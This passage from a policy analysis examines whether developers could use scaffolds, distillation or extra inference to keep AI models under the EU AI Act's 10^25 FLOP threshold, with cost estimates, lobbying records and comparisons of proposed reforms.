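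GLM-5.2's failure is consistent with this. In a 32-step simulated attack, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A scaffold can help with the second problem by supplying a better plan or memory, but it can't supply a technique the model can't carry out.

Larger models also tend to make better use of a scaffold, because the model has to write useful notes, choose the right tools and understand error messages. GPT-5.4-nano could spot an old flaw in FreeBSD but could not reliably put its answer in the format that nano-analyzer required, and Fort had to write extensive code to interpret its output. But a model that already gets nearly everything right has little to gain from a scaffold. Scaffolds therefore narrow the gap most on tasks that the large model has almost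 mastered, which are seldom the tasks a developer would train a large model for.

### How later models absorb scaffold gains

A scaffold's advantage also shrinks as developers train new models. When a scaffold makes a model plan before it acts, check its work and try again, developers can train the next model on records of the successful runs, or reward it for finishing tasks inside the scaffold. The new model then plans and checks without being told to. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as an instruction in the prompt and became a standard part of training.

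METR found that Opus 4.5 did about as well in a bare loop as in a product with sub-agents and elaborate instructions. This may be because the model had already learned much of what the instructions ask for, though METR's experiment doesn't test that explanation directly. Some developers intend to move capability from scaffolds into models. Lou and colleagues, for example, built game-playing agents with code harnesses and hope to train those agents' abilities back into the underlying model.

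Absorbing a scaffold takes little of the compute that the EU counts. Suppose the developer in the running example has its 100-billion-parameter model attempt 10 million tasks, writing 50,000 tokens for each, and a tenth of the attempts succeed. Writing the attempts takes

2 × (1 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^11) = 1 × 10^23 FLOP,

and training once on the successful ones takes another 3 × 10^22. Together that is 1.3% of the threshold, even with the failures included. Reading tool results would add to the figure. The developer can therefore move such gains into its weights and probably stay below 10^25 FLOP, but the rival with the larger model can do so just as easily.

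Some parts of a scaffold are hard to train into a model. A model can learn to request a test but not what the test will show, and it can't learn in advance what a customer's files contain. On ARC-AGI-3, the later model, Astra, improved but still needed the scaffold's help. In the Standard harness, it scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of that improvement came from the model. The Provider Adapter added another 37 points, because even a much better model can't use reasoning that the harness has discarded.

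## Cost, motive and observed conduct

Even when a smaller model with a good scaffold can match a larger one, the developer benefits only if the substitute is cheaper overall. Staying below the threshold pays when

D + T > (I × N) + E + L

where D is the cost of the duties avoided and T the training cost saved. On the other side, I is the extra inference cost per answer, N the number of answers, E the cost of building and maintaining the scaffold, and L the profit lost where the substitute does worse.

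### The break-even point

The developer in the running example saves about $28 million in chip costs by training just under 10^25 FLOP instead of at 5 × 10^25. At the exchange rate given earlier, the substitute's answers cost 2 to 5 times as much as the larger model's. If the larger model's answers cost $0.01 each, the substitute's cost $0.01 to $0.04 more. The training saving would cover that extra cost for 0.7 to 2.8 billion answers, before counting engineering costs or lost sales. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT users were sending more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, so a service of that size would use up the saving within about a day.

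The $28 million estimate is probably too low, because it uses Heim and Koessler's optimistic chip prices. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million to train V3, or about $17 million per 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, the saving is about $68 million. Smaller developers may pay far more per operation. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a small "sovereign" model, reports a cost of €500,000 for 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or almost €90 million per 10^25 FLOP, though on older chips.

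There are few public estimates of what the systemic-risk duties cost. The closest available figures concern the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (Laurer, Renda and Yeung, 2021) estimates that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. Evaluating a leading model and protecting it against theft surely costs more. Assuming, for illustration, a team of 20 specialists at $500,000 each, the staff alone would cost $10 million a year.

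The duties change the developer's decision only if the extra costs are greater than the saving on training but less than that saving plus the cost of the duties. If the extra costs are lower, the developer would choose the smaller model without any law, and if they are higher, it trains the larger model and complies. The width of this range depends on how far the planned model would have exceeded the threshold. The table compares the running example with a developer that planned a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That developer has to make up only a factor of 1.2, which by the same method makes each answer 10% to 20% more expensive. Both columns cover one year and leave out engineering costs and lost sales.

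| | Planned at 5 × 10^25 | Planned at 1.2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost saved | $28 million | $1.4 million |
| Extra cost per billion answers | $10 million to $40 million | $1 million to $2 million |
| Break-even without any duties | 0.7 to 2.8 billion answers | 0.7 to 1.4 billion answers |
| Break-even if duties cost $10 million | 0.95 to 3.8 billion answers | 5.7 to 11.4 billion answers |

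At the lower inference cost, the law changes the first developer's decision only if that developer expects between 2.8 and 3.8 billion answers. For the second developer, the range is 1.4 to 11.4 billion. The developers most likely to train less because of the law are therefore those whose models would otherwise be slightly above the threshold, and they give up little capability by doing so.

Not every answer needs extra inference, however. An ordinary answer from the smaller model costs about $0.0045, less than half the larger model's price. If the developer uses extra inference only for difficult answers, and these make up less than about 12% to 36% of the total, the smaller model is cheaper to run overall. A company would then have good reason to choose it even without the AI Act.

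Developers with few users and valuable tasks have the most to gain from moving capability into scaffolds. In the running example, a company that sells a million analyses a year would pay only $10,000 to $40,000 more for inference. Even spending 100 times the larger model's price on every answer would add $1 million. But such a company can usually rent a model or fine-tune an open one, in which case it has no large training run to shrink. The incentive therefore applies mainly to specialist firms and state-backed projects that insist on having their own general-purpose model.

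The saving on duties is also uncertain, because a model below the threshold could still be designated. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that such models may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". For example, a developer that puts the chance of early designation at 30% should count only 70% of the saving.

Companies with leading models have the least to gain from keeping a model below the threshold. A company whose largest model is far above 10^25 FLOP already employs evaluators and security staff, so keeping a second model below the threshold saves only the compliance costs that model would have added. The third draft of the EU's code of practice would have reduced those costs. According to the lobbying paper *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a provider would not have had to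 repeat the safety process for a model derived from one that had already been through it, provided the new model was no more capable and created no new risks.

The drafters of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If more than 100 models exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects, either a few companies will account for most of them, or many newcomers will face the full cost of compliance for the first time and so have a stronger motive to stay below the threshold.

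### No documented case

As of October 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a developer sizing a model to avoid a compute threshold, whether in a leaked plan, a regulator's finding or a company statement. This is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because companies make these decisions in private, most leading ones don't publish their training compute, and a provider below the EU threshold normally doesn't have to notify regulators.

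Legal scholars have predicted that developers will avoid compute thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a 2024 article by Sandra Wachter, who argued that the EU threshold gives providers a reason "to optimize models to fall under the threshold" without making them less dangerous. Their paper explains how developers could do this but does not name any that have.

There are too few models to test well for a cluster just below 10^25 FLOP and a shortage just above. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 above the threshold at the end of 2024. Outside compute estimates for closed models can also be wrong by a factor of two or more, so outsiders could not reliably tell a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP from one at 1.1 × 10^25.

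Some developers do publish how their training compute compares with the threshold. *Thomson* (2026), a report on further training of existing models, gives 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger of its two models, or 7.1 × 10^23 if the chips had run at their full theoretical speed, and concludes that neither model falls in the systemic-risk class. *EngGPT2* makes the same point about its own total. Developers evidently know where the threshold is, but *Thomson*'s total is about a twentieth of it and *EngGPT2*'s is less than a hundredth, so the threshold can hardly have limited what either developer did.

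### Smaller models with other explanations

Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Its explanation is commercial: reasoning training was improving models more cheaply than further pre-training, and OpenAI could release a better product sooner by applying it to a smaller base model.

A wish to avoid thresholds doesn't explain the choice well. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so GPT-5 is very unlikely to be below the EU threshold of 10^25. A 10^26 threshold is not an easy explanation either. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, President Trump had already revoked the executive order that contained one, and California's governor had not yet signed SB 53.

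DeepSeek's R1 stayed below 10^25 FLOP, at roughly 4 × 10^24, while matching OpenAI's o1 on some tests. But DeepSeek had a more pressing reason than the threshold to limit compute, because US export controls restricted the chips it could buy. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek also published the figures needed to calculate this total, though a company relying on a lawful exclusion has no need to hide it.

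The Commission treated DeepSeek's result as a technical development. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, a legal news service, that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, while many other models had probably crossed the threshold. He said the threshold should change over time and the Commission should add capability benchmarks to it.

Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, came much closer to the threshold. *Apertus* (2025) puts the training compute of its 70-billion-parameter version at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, two-thirds of the EU threshold. The project's history gives no sign that the team was trying to stay below it. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus* that the team had planned to train on 9 trillion tokens and extended the run to 15 trillion. By the standard formula, this raised the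 total from about 3.8 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, closer to the threshold.

The team's stated aims were open data and broad language coverage. It trained on text in 1,811 languages, removed material from websites that had opted out of AI training, and designed its filters to meet the AI Act's data rules. As of its 2025 report, the team had not yet applied the reinforcement learning that usually improves mathematics and coding, which is one of the cheapest ways to recover capability. Its 70-billion-parameter model scored 31% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while Llama 3.3 70B, which took about as much training compute, scored 60%. A developer seeking frontier performance from a model below the threshold would have started with such techniques.

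Apertus may still become a test of the counting rules. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports another 1.5 million chip-hours of pre-training on the 70-billion-parameter model. The first version took about 6 million, so at the same compute per chip-hour the update adds about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the Commission treats it as further work on the same model, the total is about 8.4 × 10^24, already above the 7.7 × 10^24 that a cautious developer would aim for. Another update of the same size would bring the total to about the 10^25 threshold. The team could then notify the Commission, stop updating the model or train a new one from scratch, and outsiders would have an unusually clear view of its choice.

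### Lobbying over the count

Some companies have openly tried to change which compute counts toward the thresholds. The lobbying paper on the draft guidelines asked the EU to drop the requirement to track compute used for synthetic data. The Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, identifies Microsoft Deutschland GmbH as the paper's author and records that the company sent it to Germany's economics ministry on 23 June 2025.

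Microsoft argued that developers rarely train on everything they generate, and that they can't isolate the compute behind the part they keep. The first point is fair. The second matters less under the Commission's final rule, which counts discarded samples too, so a developer needs only the total. Microsoft's proposal would have made a large difference to a developer relying on distillation, cutting the count for the student model in the earlier worked example from 9.8 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

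Microsoft had a direct interest because of its phi models. But phi-4 took only about 10^24 FLOP even counting its synthetic data, so the change would not have moved it across the threshold. A wish to avoid extra record-keeping explains the request at least as well.

The paper also asked the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties for model providers began in August 2025. At that threshold, the presumption would not have applied to the planned model in the running example. The paper further requested that developers be allowed to choose a capability test instead of counting compute. Microsoft considers capability tests the best measure in principle and acknowledges that a compute threshold can miss large gains made with little compute. An optional test would not fix that, because a developer with a capable model below the threshold would have no reason to choose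 it.

One passage, in which Microsoft warned of "perverse incentives", comes close to describing avoidance. The draft guidelines could have placed a modified model in the systemic-risk class if the original training and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft warned that a company might, for example, skip minor safety modifications to keep its model below the threshold. The warning is hypothetical, and Microsoft used it to argue for a looser rule. As Microsoft wanted, the final one-third test for other companies' modifications doesn't add the two amounts together, but this alone doesn't show that its objection was the reason.

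BSA (2025), a trade association of business software companies, objected in the same consultation that a rigid compute threshold creates legal uncertainty and may misidentify which companies the law covers. Such lobbying suggests that companies expect the compute count to burden them, but it doesn't show whether any of them changed a training run.

### Chips and company sizes

Nvidia is a well-documented case of a company designing products to fit a technical limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing speed with a link to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more. The link on Nvidia's A100 ran at exactly 600. By November the company was offering China the A800, essentially the same chip with its link slowed to 400, and said openly that the new chip met the government's test. It later made the H800 in the same way, and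 DeepSeek used that chip to train V3.

A year later the government removed link speed from the test and tightened the limits on processing performance. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's processing speed but faster access to memory, which helps with inference. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well. This closely parallels staying below a compute threshold, because each time Nvidia reduced the property the rule measured and kept or improved others that customers valued.

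Nvidia stood to lose sales across a large market if its chips exceeded the limit, whereas an AI developer above the EU threshold can keep selling its model once it meets its duties. Nvidia's example therefore shows that companies will limit a product's performance to keep a market, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so to save on compliance staff.

Studies of company size are a closer match for the EU's situation, because crossing the threshold brings duties rather than a ban. In France, many labour rules apply from 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a cluster of firms just below that number and a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, so a fairly modest burden was enough to affect behaviour. Later work by Askenazy, Breda and colleagues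 suggests that much of the cluster came from firms under-reporting their staff. A compute threshold is similarly open to under-reporting, because providers calculate their own totals.

Most of the French firms that stay at 49 employees would otherwise have grown to just over 50. A firm that needs 250 employees doesn't shrink to 49 to avoid paperwork, and giving up four-fifths of a planned training run is a proportionally similar cut. The closest AI equivalent is a newcomer whose only model would use slightly more than 10^25 FLOP. The companies with the most capable models are more like firms that passed 50 employees long ago, because their largest models already bring them under the rules.

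## Rules that could close the gap

The developer in the running example has trained its model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, put it in a good scaffold and released it. A reform could bring this developer under the systemic-risk duties by changing what counts towards the compute total, lowering the threshold or testing the finished product. It could also apply to the company instead of the model, or regulate how people use the product.

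### Discounts for reused models

Pistillo and Villalobos keep training compute as the basic measure but adjust it for techniques that save compute. They propose two rules for distillation. One would extend the duties to every student model whose teacher is above the threshold. The other would divide the threshold by the factor by which distillation reduces compute, which they estimate at up to ten. Dividing by ten would lower the EU threshold for distilled models from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP.

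Both rules would cover the student in the earlier worked count, because its teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and its own total never falls below 1.8 × 10^24. Only the lower threshold would cover DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, at 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because its teacher, R1, stayed below 10^25. The teacher rule also has no minimum, so a university group that fine-tuned a small model on a few thousand answers from a leading model would have the same duties as the company that built the leading model. New York's abandoned clause avoided this by exempting students that cost $5 million or less.

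The tenfold discount is probably too large. The best evidence for it, the 60% saving in MiniLLM, would justify a threshold of 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

They also propose a discount for model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. Estimates of the saving range from 20% to 76%. For expanded models, they suggest an EU threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP or, more cautiously, 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If a developer both distils and expands a model, the savings may overlap, in which case multiplying the two discounts would overstate the total saving. The regulator also has to find out which techniques the developer used, and companies often don't publish this.

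They wrote their fine-tuning rule for the US executive order that President Trump later revoked, but it is also relevant to a gap in the EU's rules. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. By one scaling law, 14.4% more training lowers a model's error by 2%, which they treat as the smallest reliable improvement. The Commission's limit for changes by another company is higher, at a third of the original compute. In the earlier example, a second company added 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 22%, to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, and neither company had to report that the total had passed 10^25. A 15% limit would make the second company responsible. It would still miss some reasoning training, which can change a model a great deal with less than 10% of the original compute.

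### Converting inference into training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos also want regulators to convert extra inference into training compute. The baseline is the inference compute of a model whose size and training data are in balance. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, they put this at about 10^11 FLOP per request. If a model uses more than the baseline, the regulator works out how much extra training would have brought the same improvement and adds it to the model's training compute.

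This rule would cover the developer in the example. Its model is 1% below the threshold, so at the usual exchange rate, using 1% to 1.5% more inference than the baseline would put it over.

But the baseline is far too low for a whole request. By the standard formula, a model with 50 billion parameters uses 10^11 FLOP for a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would use a thousand times the baseline, which the exchange rate converts into a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP could then reach the EU threshold with one such answer. The baseline would have to reflect the compute used for a typical answer or task, and regulators would need to revise it as models reason for longer.

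A weighted sum of logarithms is simpler. Ord's rule of thumb, described earlier, adds 0.7 orders of magnitude of training for each order of magnitude of extra inference. As a legal test, it would require

C × I^0.7 ≤ 10^25,

where C is training compute in FLOP and I is the number of times the model's normal inference that it uses. At ten times the normal inference, the developer would have to train with less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP to stay below the threshold. At a thousand times the normal inference, the limit would be 8 × 10^22, which is lower than the level at which the EU normally treats a model as general-purpose.

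Ord offers the formula as a way to measure capability but warns against relying on it too much. The evidence he cites supports weights from 0.5 to 1, so at ten times the normal inference, the developer's model would count as anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The right weight also depends on the task, so a single weight set in law would overcount inference on medical questions, where extra tokens barely help, and undercount it on tasks where answers are easy to check.

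### Why inference is hard to count

Both formulas need a figure for the model's inference, which depends partly on its customers. Suppose three customers use the same model on the billing bug. One asks for a single attempt, another runs a scaffold that makes twenty, and the third has a valuable system to repair and pays for 100,000. An average over all customers would hide the third customer's usage. A maximum would put almost every model over the threshold, because a customer can always send the request again. A total would mainly measure how popular the product is.

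Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already record the tokens used in each request. These records don't show which requests belong to the same task, and a customer can spread one task over several accounts or providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies estimate each customer's total compute, which is an upper limit on what any single job could have used. This would let a cloud company rule out customers too small to have run a large job, but it couldn't distinguish one enormous search from a million short chats without further information. If a developer releases its model's weights, customers can run the model on their own chips, where the developer can't meter their use.

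In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord makes the more basic objection that a threshold including inference would depend on how people use a model, whereas training thresholds identify models that are themselves dangerous. He proposes keeping the main threshold and adding a lower one, for example 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. The provider knows before release whether it has done that training, so nobody has to predict what customers will do.

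At 10^24 FLOP, this rule would cover DeepSeek's R1. It would also cover the developer in the example if that developer had trained its model to reason. It would not cover Apertus as described in 2025, before it had any such training. Ord proposed his lower threshold alongside the American one of 10^26, which is a hundred times higher. The same ratio in the EU would give 10^23, and almost every general-purpose model trained to reason would then be presumed to pose systemic risk. Reasoning training is now so common that the lower threshold would soon be the one that usually applies. Ord concedes that a second threshold makes the rules more complicated and their boundaries less clear.

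### Counting everything before release

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, concentrate on what the developer spends before the final system exists. Their seven principles are:

- count all the compute and technical costs of the project;
- leave out open resources that the developer obtained for free;
- leave out work done only to reduce risks to society;
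- accept reasonable estimates;
- require an itemised report that others can audit;
- set independent thresholds for cost and compute;
- update the thresholds and standards regularly.

Under these principles, a student model's total training compute would include the compute used to train its teacher. In the worked count, the total would rise from 9.8 × 10^24 to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Casper and colleagues argue that the Commission's draft guidelines were right to count the teacher's training compute, which the final version leaves out.

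The principles would also raise the compute total of a developer that doesn't distil, because they include discarded branches of training and intermediate results recomputed to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations to the usual six per parameter and token, which would raise a total of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to about 1.3 × 10^25. Building scaffolds also counts as development, so the total would probably include the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to build the library of solved programming problems in an earlier example. A developer could respond by leaving more room below the threshold and doing more of the work after release.

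Developers could also use the exemption for open resources to stay below a threshold. A developer that distils a freely downloadable model would count the compute it spends running that model, but not the compute someone else spent training it. Casper and colleagues defend the exemption on the grounds that records for open models are often poor and that anyone can use them anyway. They would add an exception for resources the same developer released shortly before the project, for instance within six months. Without that exception, a developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and restart its compute count at zero.

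A separate cost threshold would help where compute is hard to establish. A company that buys answers from a rival's model may not know how many operations they took, but it has an invoice showing what it paid, and an auditor would be very unlikely to miss the $200 million in the earlier example.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such accounting creates paperwork and requires companies to share sensitive information with regulators. It can also overcount. If one large teacher model is used to train ten students, the teacher's full compute counts toward each student, even a tiny one meant for phones. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or families of models instead, but leave the details to others. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, employed or funded all three authors.

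### A lower threshold with a margin

A regulator could also keep the counting rules and lower the threshold to allow for what developers add after training. If those additions are worth a fivefold increase in training compute, the threshold should be 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer would then have to cut its planned run by a factor of 25. At the usual exchange rate between training and inference compute, making up the difference would take 25 to 125 times the smaller model's normal inference. That is about 5 to 25 times the larger model's cost per answer, compared with 2 to 5 times at the present threshold. Few mass-market products could absorb the higher cost, though a firm selling a small number of valuable analyses might.

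The drawback is the number of models that would come under the rule. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast how many there will be above each threshold by projecting the world's AI compute and dividing it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts are:

| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
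| 10^25 FLOP | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 | 47 | 81 |

The estimate of 165 models has a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Some of these models would fall outside the EU's rules because companies won't offer them in the EU or because they won't be general-purpose.

The forecast doesn't extend below 10^25 FLOP. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 adds 84 models in 2028. If lowering it to 10^24 added another 84, about 250 models would exceed it. That estimate is probably too low, because the underlying database covers only notable models and smaller ones are more likely to be missing. In 2023 the database contained four models above 10^25 FLOP and 19 above 10^24. The number of organisations grows more slowly as the threshold falls. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 with a model above 10^25 and fewer than 40 with one above 10^24.

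A threshold of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would also cover Apertus, which is well behind the leading models. Its developers would have to protect it against theft even though anyone can already download it. The margin makes more sense for light duties. A provider above the lower threshold might only have to report its compute, any teacher model and the tools it expects to offer, while heavier duties would depend on test results. The Commission would then at least know about the developer in the example.

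Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, the median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a small agency could plan for. But the threshold would rise as training runs grew. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, and the developer could release its original 5 × 10^25 model without any duties. Developers would also struggle to predict the threshold, because it would depend on rivals' runs, which may be secret.

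### Testing the finished product

Capability tests avoid most of these problems because they measure what the developer has achieved, however it did so. The closer the small model and its scaffold come to matching the leading models, the stronger the case for applying the duties. The Commission could do this through its existing power to designate models, since its criteria include the tools a model can use.

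A test's result depends on how the evaluator runs it. Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. Providers would also keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses for auditors to inspect. He suggests adding these requirements to the EU's code of practice as technical annexes. These requirements don't cover distillation. For open models, whose users control the budget, he proposes disclosure in the model's documentation instead.

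The declared budget applies to a single call to the model, so a scaffold can make a thousand calls that are each within the limit. A useful declaration would have to cover whole tasks, and evaluators would have to use strong scaffolds, which the proposal doesn't require.

McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on average on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about as much on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points, so the usual budget was already enough there. The gains differed a lot between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

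On a set of 71 short hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Even a test with a very large token budget may therefore end while a model is still improving. McFadyen and colleagues also used a deliberately simple scaffold, so their scores are a lower bound on what the models can do. They recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets instead of a single score. A regulator could then see whether performance was still rising at the largest budget and allow for further gains.

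Such tests are affordable for one product. Five attempts at each of the 71 exercises, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would use at most about 18 billion tokens. The UK institute calculated a cost of $85 per 100 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, which would bring the total to about $15,000, excluding staff. Testing a thousand scaffolds this way would cost $15 million, and many scaffolds change every week.

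No single body could test every combination of model and scaffold. The provider can't see its customers' private scaffolds, public institutes have time for only a few leading models, and most scaffold builders lack the staff and secure facilities for dangerous-capability tests. It would be more practical to divide the work. The provider would test its model in its own scaffold and the best public ones, then publish the results that are safe to release. A builder whose scaffold clearly beat those results would have to report it, and independent evaluators would check a sample.

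This would depend on outsiders noticing large gains, as Nicholas Carlini did with CORE-Bench. Someone planning an attack has no reason to report a similar discovery, so evaluators would still need to allow for scaffolds they haven't seen.

Tests also come too late to decide whether the developer must protect the weights against theft during training, which a compute threshold can do.

### Rules for companies

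*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the model is the wrong unit to regulate because the frontier moves quickly and reasoning training has already changed how developers build capable models. The paper proposes basing the rules on the company, a concept less likely to go out of date. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly propose that duties depend on features of the developer, such as its spending on AI.

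A threshold based on a company's annual spending largely removes the regulatory reason to shrink one model. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is $1 billion. A company that spends $2 billion a year could save $28 million by training the smaller model and still be far above the threshold. It could still choose the smaller model for commercial reasons, but its duties would be the same.

The threshold would miss a small company with a strong system. If the developer in the example spends $60 million a year, it is exempt no matter which model it trains. A revenue threshold would also miss a state-funded laboratory or a new company that has an advanced model before it has any sales. A large company might also move its AI work into a subsidiary or a formally independent partner, so the law would have to count connected companies together, as Casper and colleagues do when they define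 a developer.

Company rules can also burden firms that spend heavily on harmless products, such as recommendation systems. They suit duties that belong to the organisation, such as security, internal reporting and whistleblower protection. They are less useful for deciding which model needs testing for hacking ability.

New York's amended law requires internal-risk reporting only from developers with both a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue. A company above the revenue threshold can avoid this reporting by keeping all its models below 10^26 operations. If meeting either condition were enough, keeping its models below the compute threshold would no longer exempt it, but the law would also cover large companies with no advanced model.

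### Duties at the point of use

Some duties could apply when people use a model, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Ansari assessed 20 ways to apply such duties. Some monitor use, for example by counting tokens or identifying customers. Some verify providers' claims, and others enforce limits by filtering answers, restricting an agent's actions or suspending an account.

He found that at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially for 15 of the 20 mechanisms. Two more could be ready in two to three years. Another two need longer research, including mathematical proofs that a provider ran the model it claims to have run. The last, measuring the energy use of each request for regulatory purposes, is speculative. A second reviewer rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. The ratings rely mainly on providers' documentation and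 research papers, so they show that the technology exists but not how well it would work as regulation.

Anthropic's rate limits would slow down a new customer but hardly affect a large one. Its lowest paid tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute for some models, and its highest allowed up to 10 million. The simulated network attack described earlier needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens. If all of those counted as input, the attack would take almost 17 hours on the lowest tier and three minutes on the highest.

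The mechanisms work best when the company running the model cooperates and the threat comes from an ordinary user. Ansari considered 12 combinations of an adversary's role and resources, and judged output filters adequate in two, partly adequate in five and inadequate in five. No mechanism was adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. Someone who can fine-tune the model can also remove safeguards built into its weights, though controls outside the model may survive.

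This weakness matters for avoidance because the developer in the example runs its own model, so the company that may want to escape its duties also controls the meters, customer records and filters. An auditor could compare the developer's token records with its bills, but only with access to both. If the developer releases its weights, the controls on its own servers no longer apply to people who run the model elsewhere. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy, unlike measuring the compute used in a training run.

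### How much a threshold has to catch

The table shows how each type of rule applies to the developer in the example. Unless otherwise noted, the developer doesn't distil its model.

| Rule | Would it apply to the developer? | How the developer could still avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for distilled models | Only if it distils | Rely on inference and tools |
| Inference converted into training compute | Yes, with almost any extra inference | Leave retries to customers, where nobody can link them |
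| 10^24 FLOP for reasoning models | Yes, if it trained the model to reason | Rely on the scaffold alone |
| All compute before release | Probably, at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Train slightly less and do more after release |
| 2 × 10^24 FLOP for all models | Yes | Cut the planned run by a factor of 25 |
| Tests with strong scaffolds | Yes, if the product matches leading models | Hide the best scaffold or the largest budget |
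| Company spending | Depends on its total spending | Split the company |
| Duties at the point of use | Yes, if they cover all providers | Release the weights |

Defenders of the present thresholds would answer that a threshold doesn't have to catch this developer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and calls for a way to update it. Such a filter only has to find most of the leading models at little cost. The cost estimates suggest that most developers who stay below the threshold to avoid duties would otherwise have exceeded it only slightly. If so, the regulator loses little by missing them.

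This is a good reason not to make the compute count cover every technique that might replace training. A count with separate discounts for distillation, expansion and inference would lose much of the simplicity that made it attractive, and it would give developers more definitions to work around.

The defence is weaker where a smaller model can do serious harm without being among the best, and hacking is the clearest example. In such cases, the regulator needs a way to learn about capable systems below the threshold, because finding most of the leading models isn't enough.
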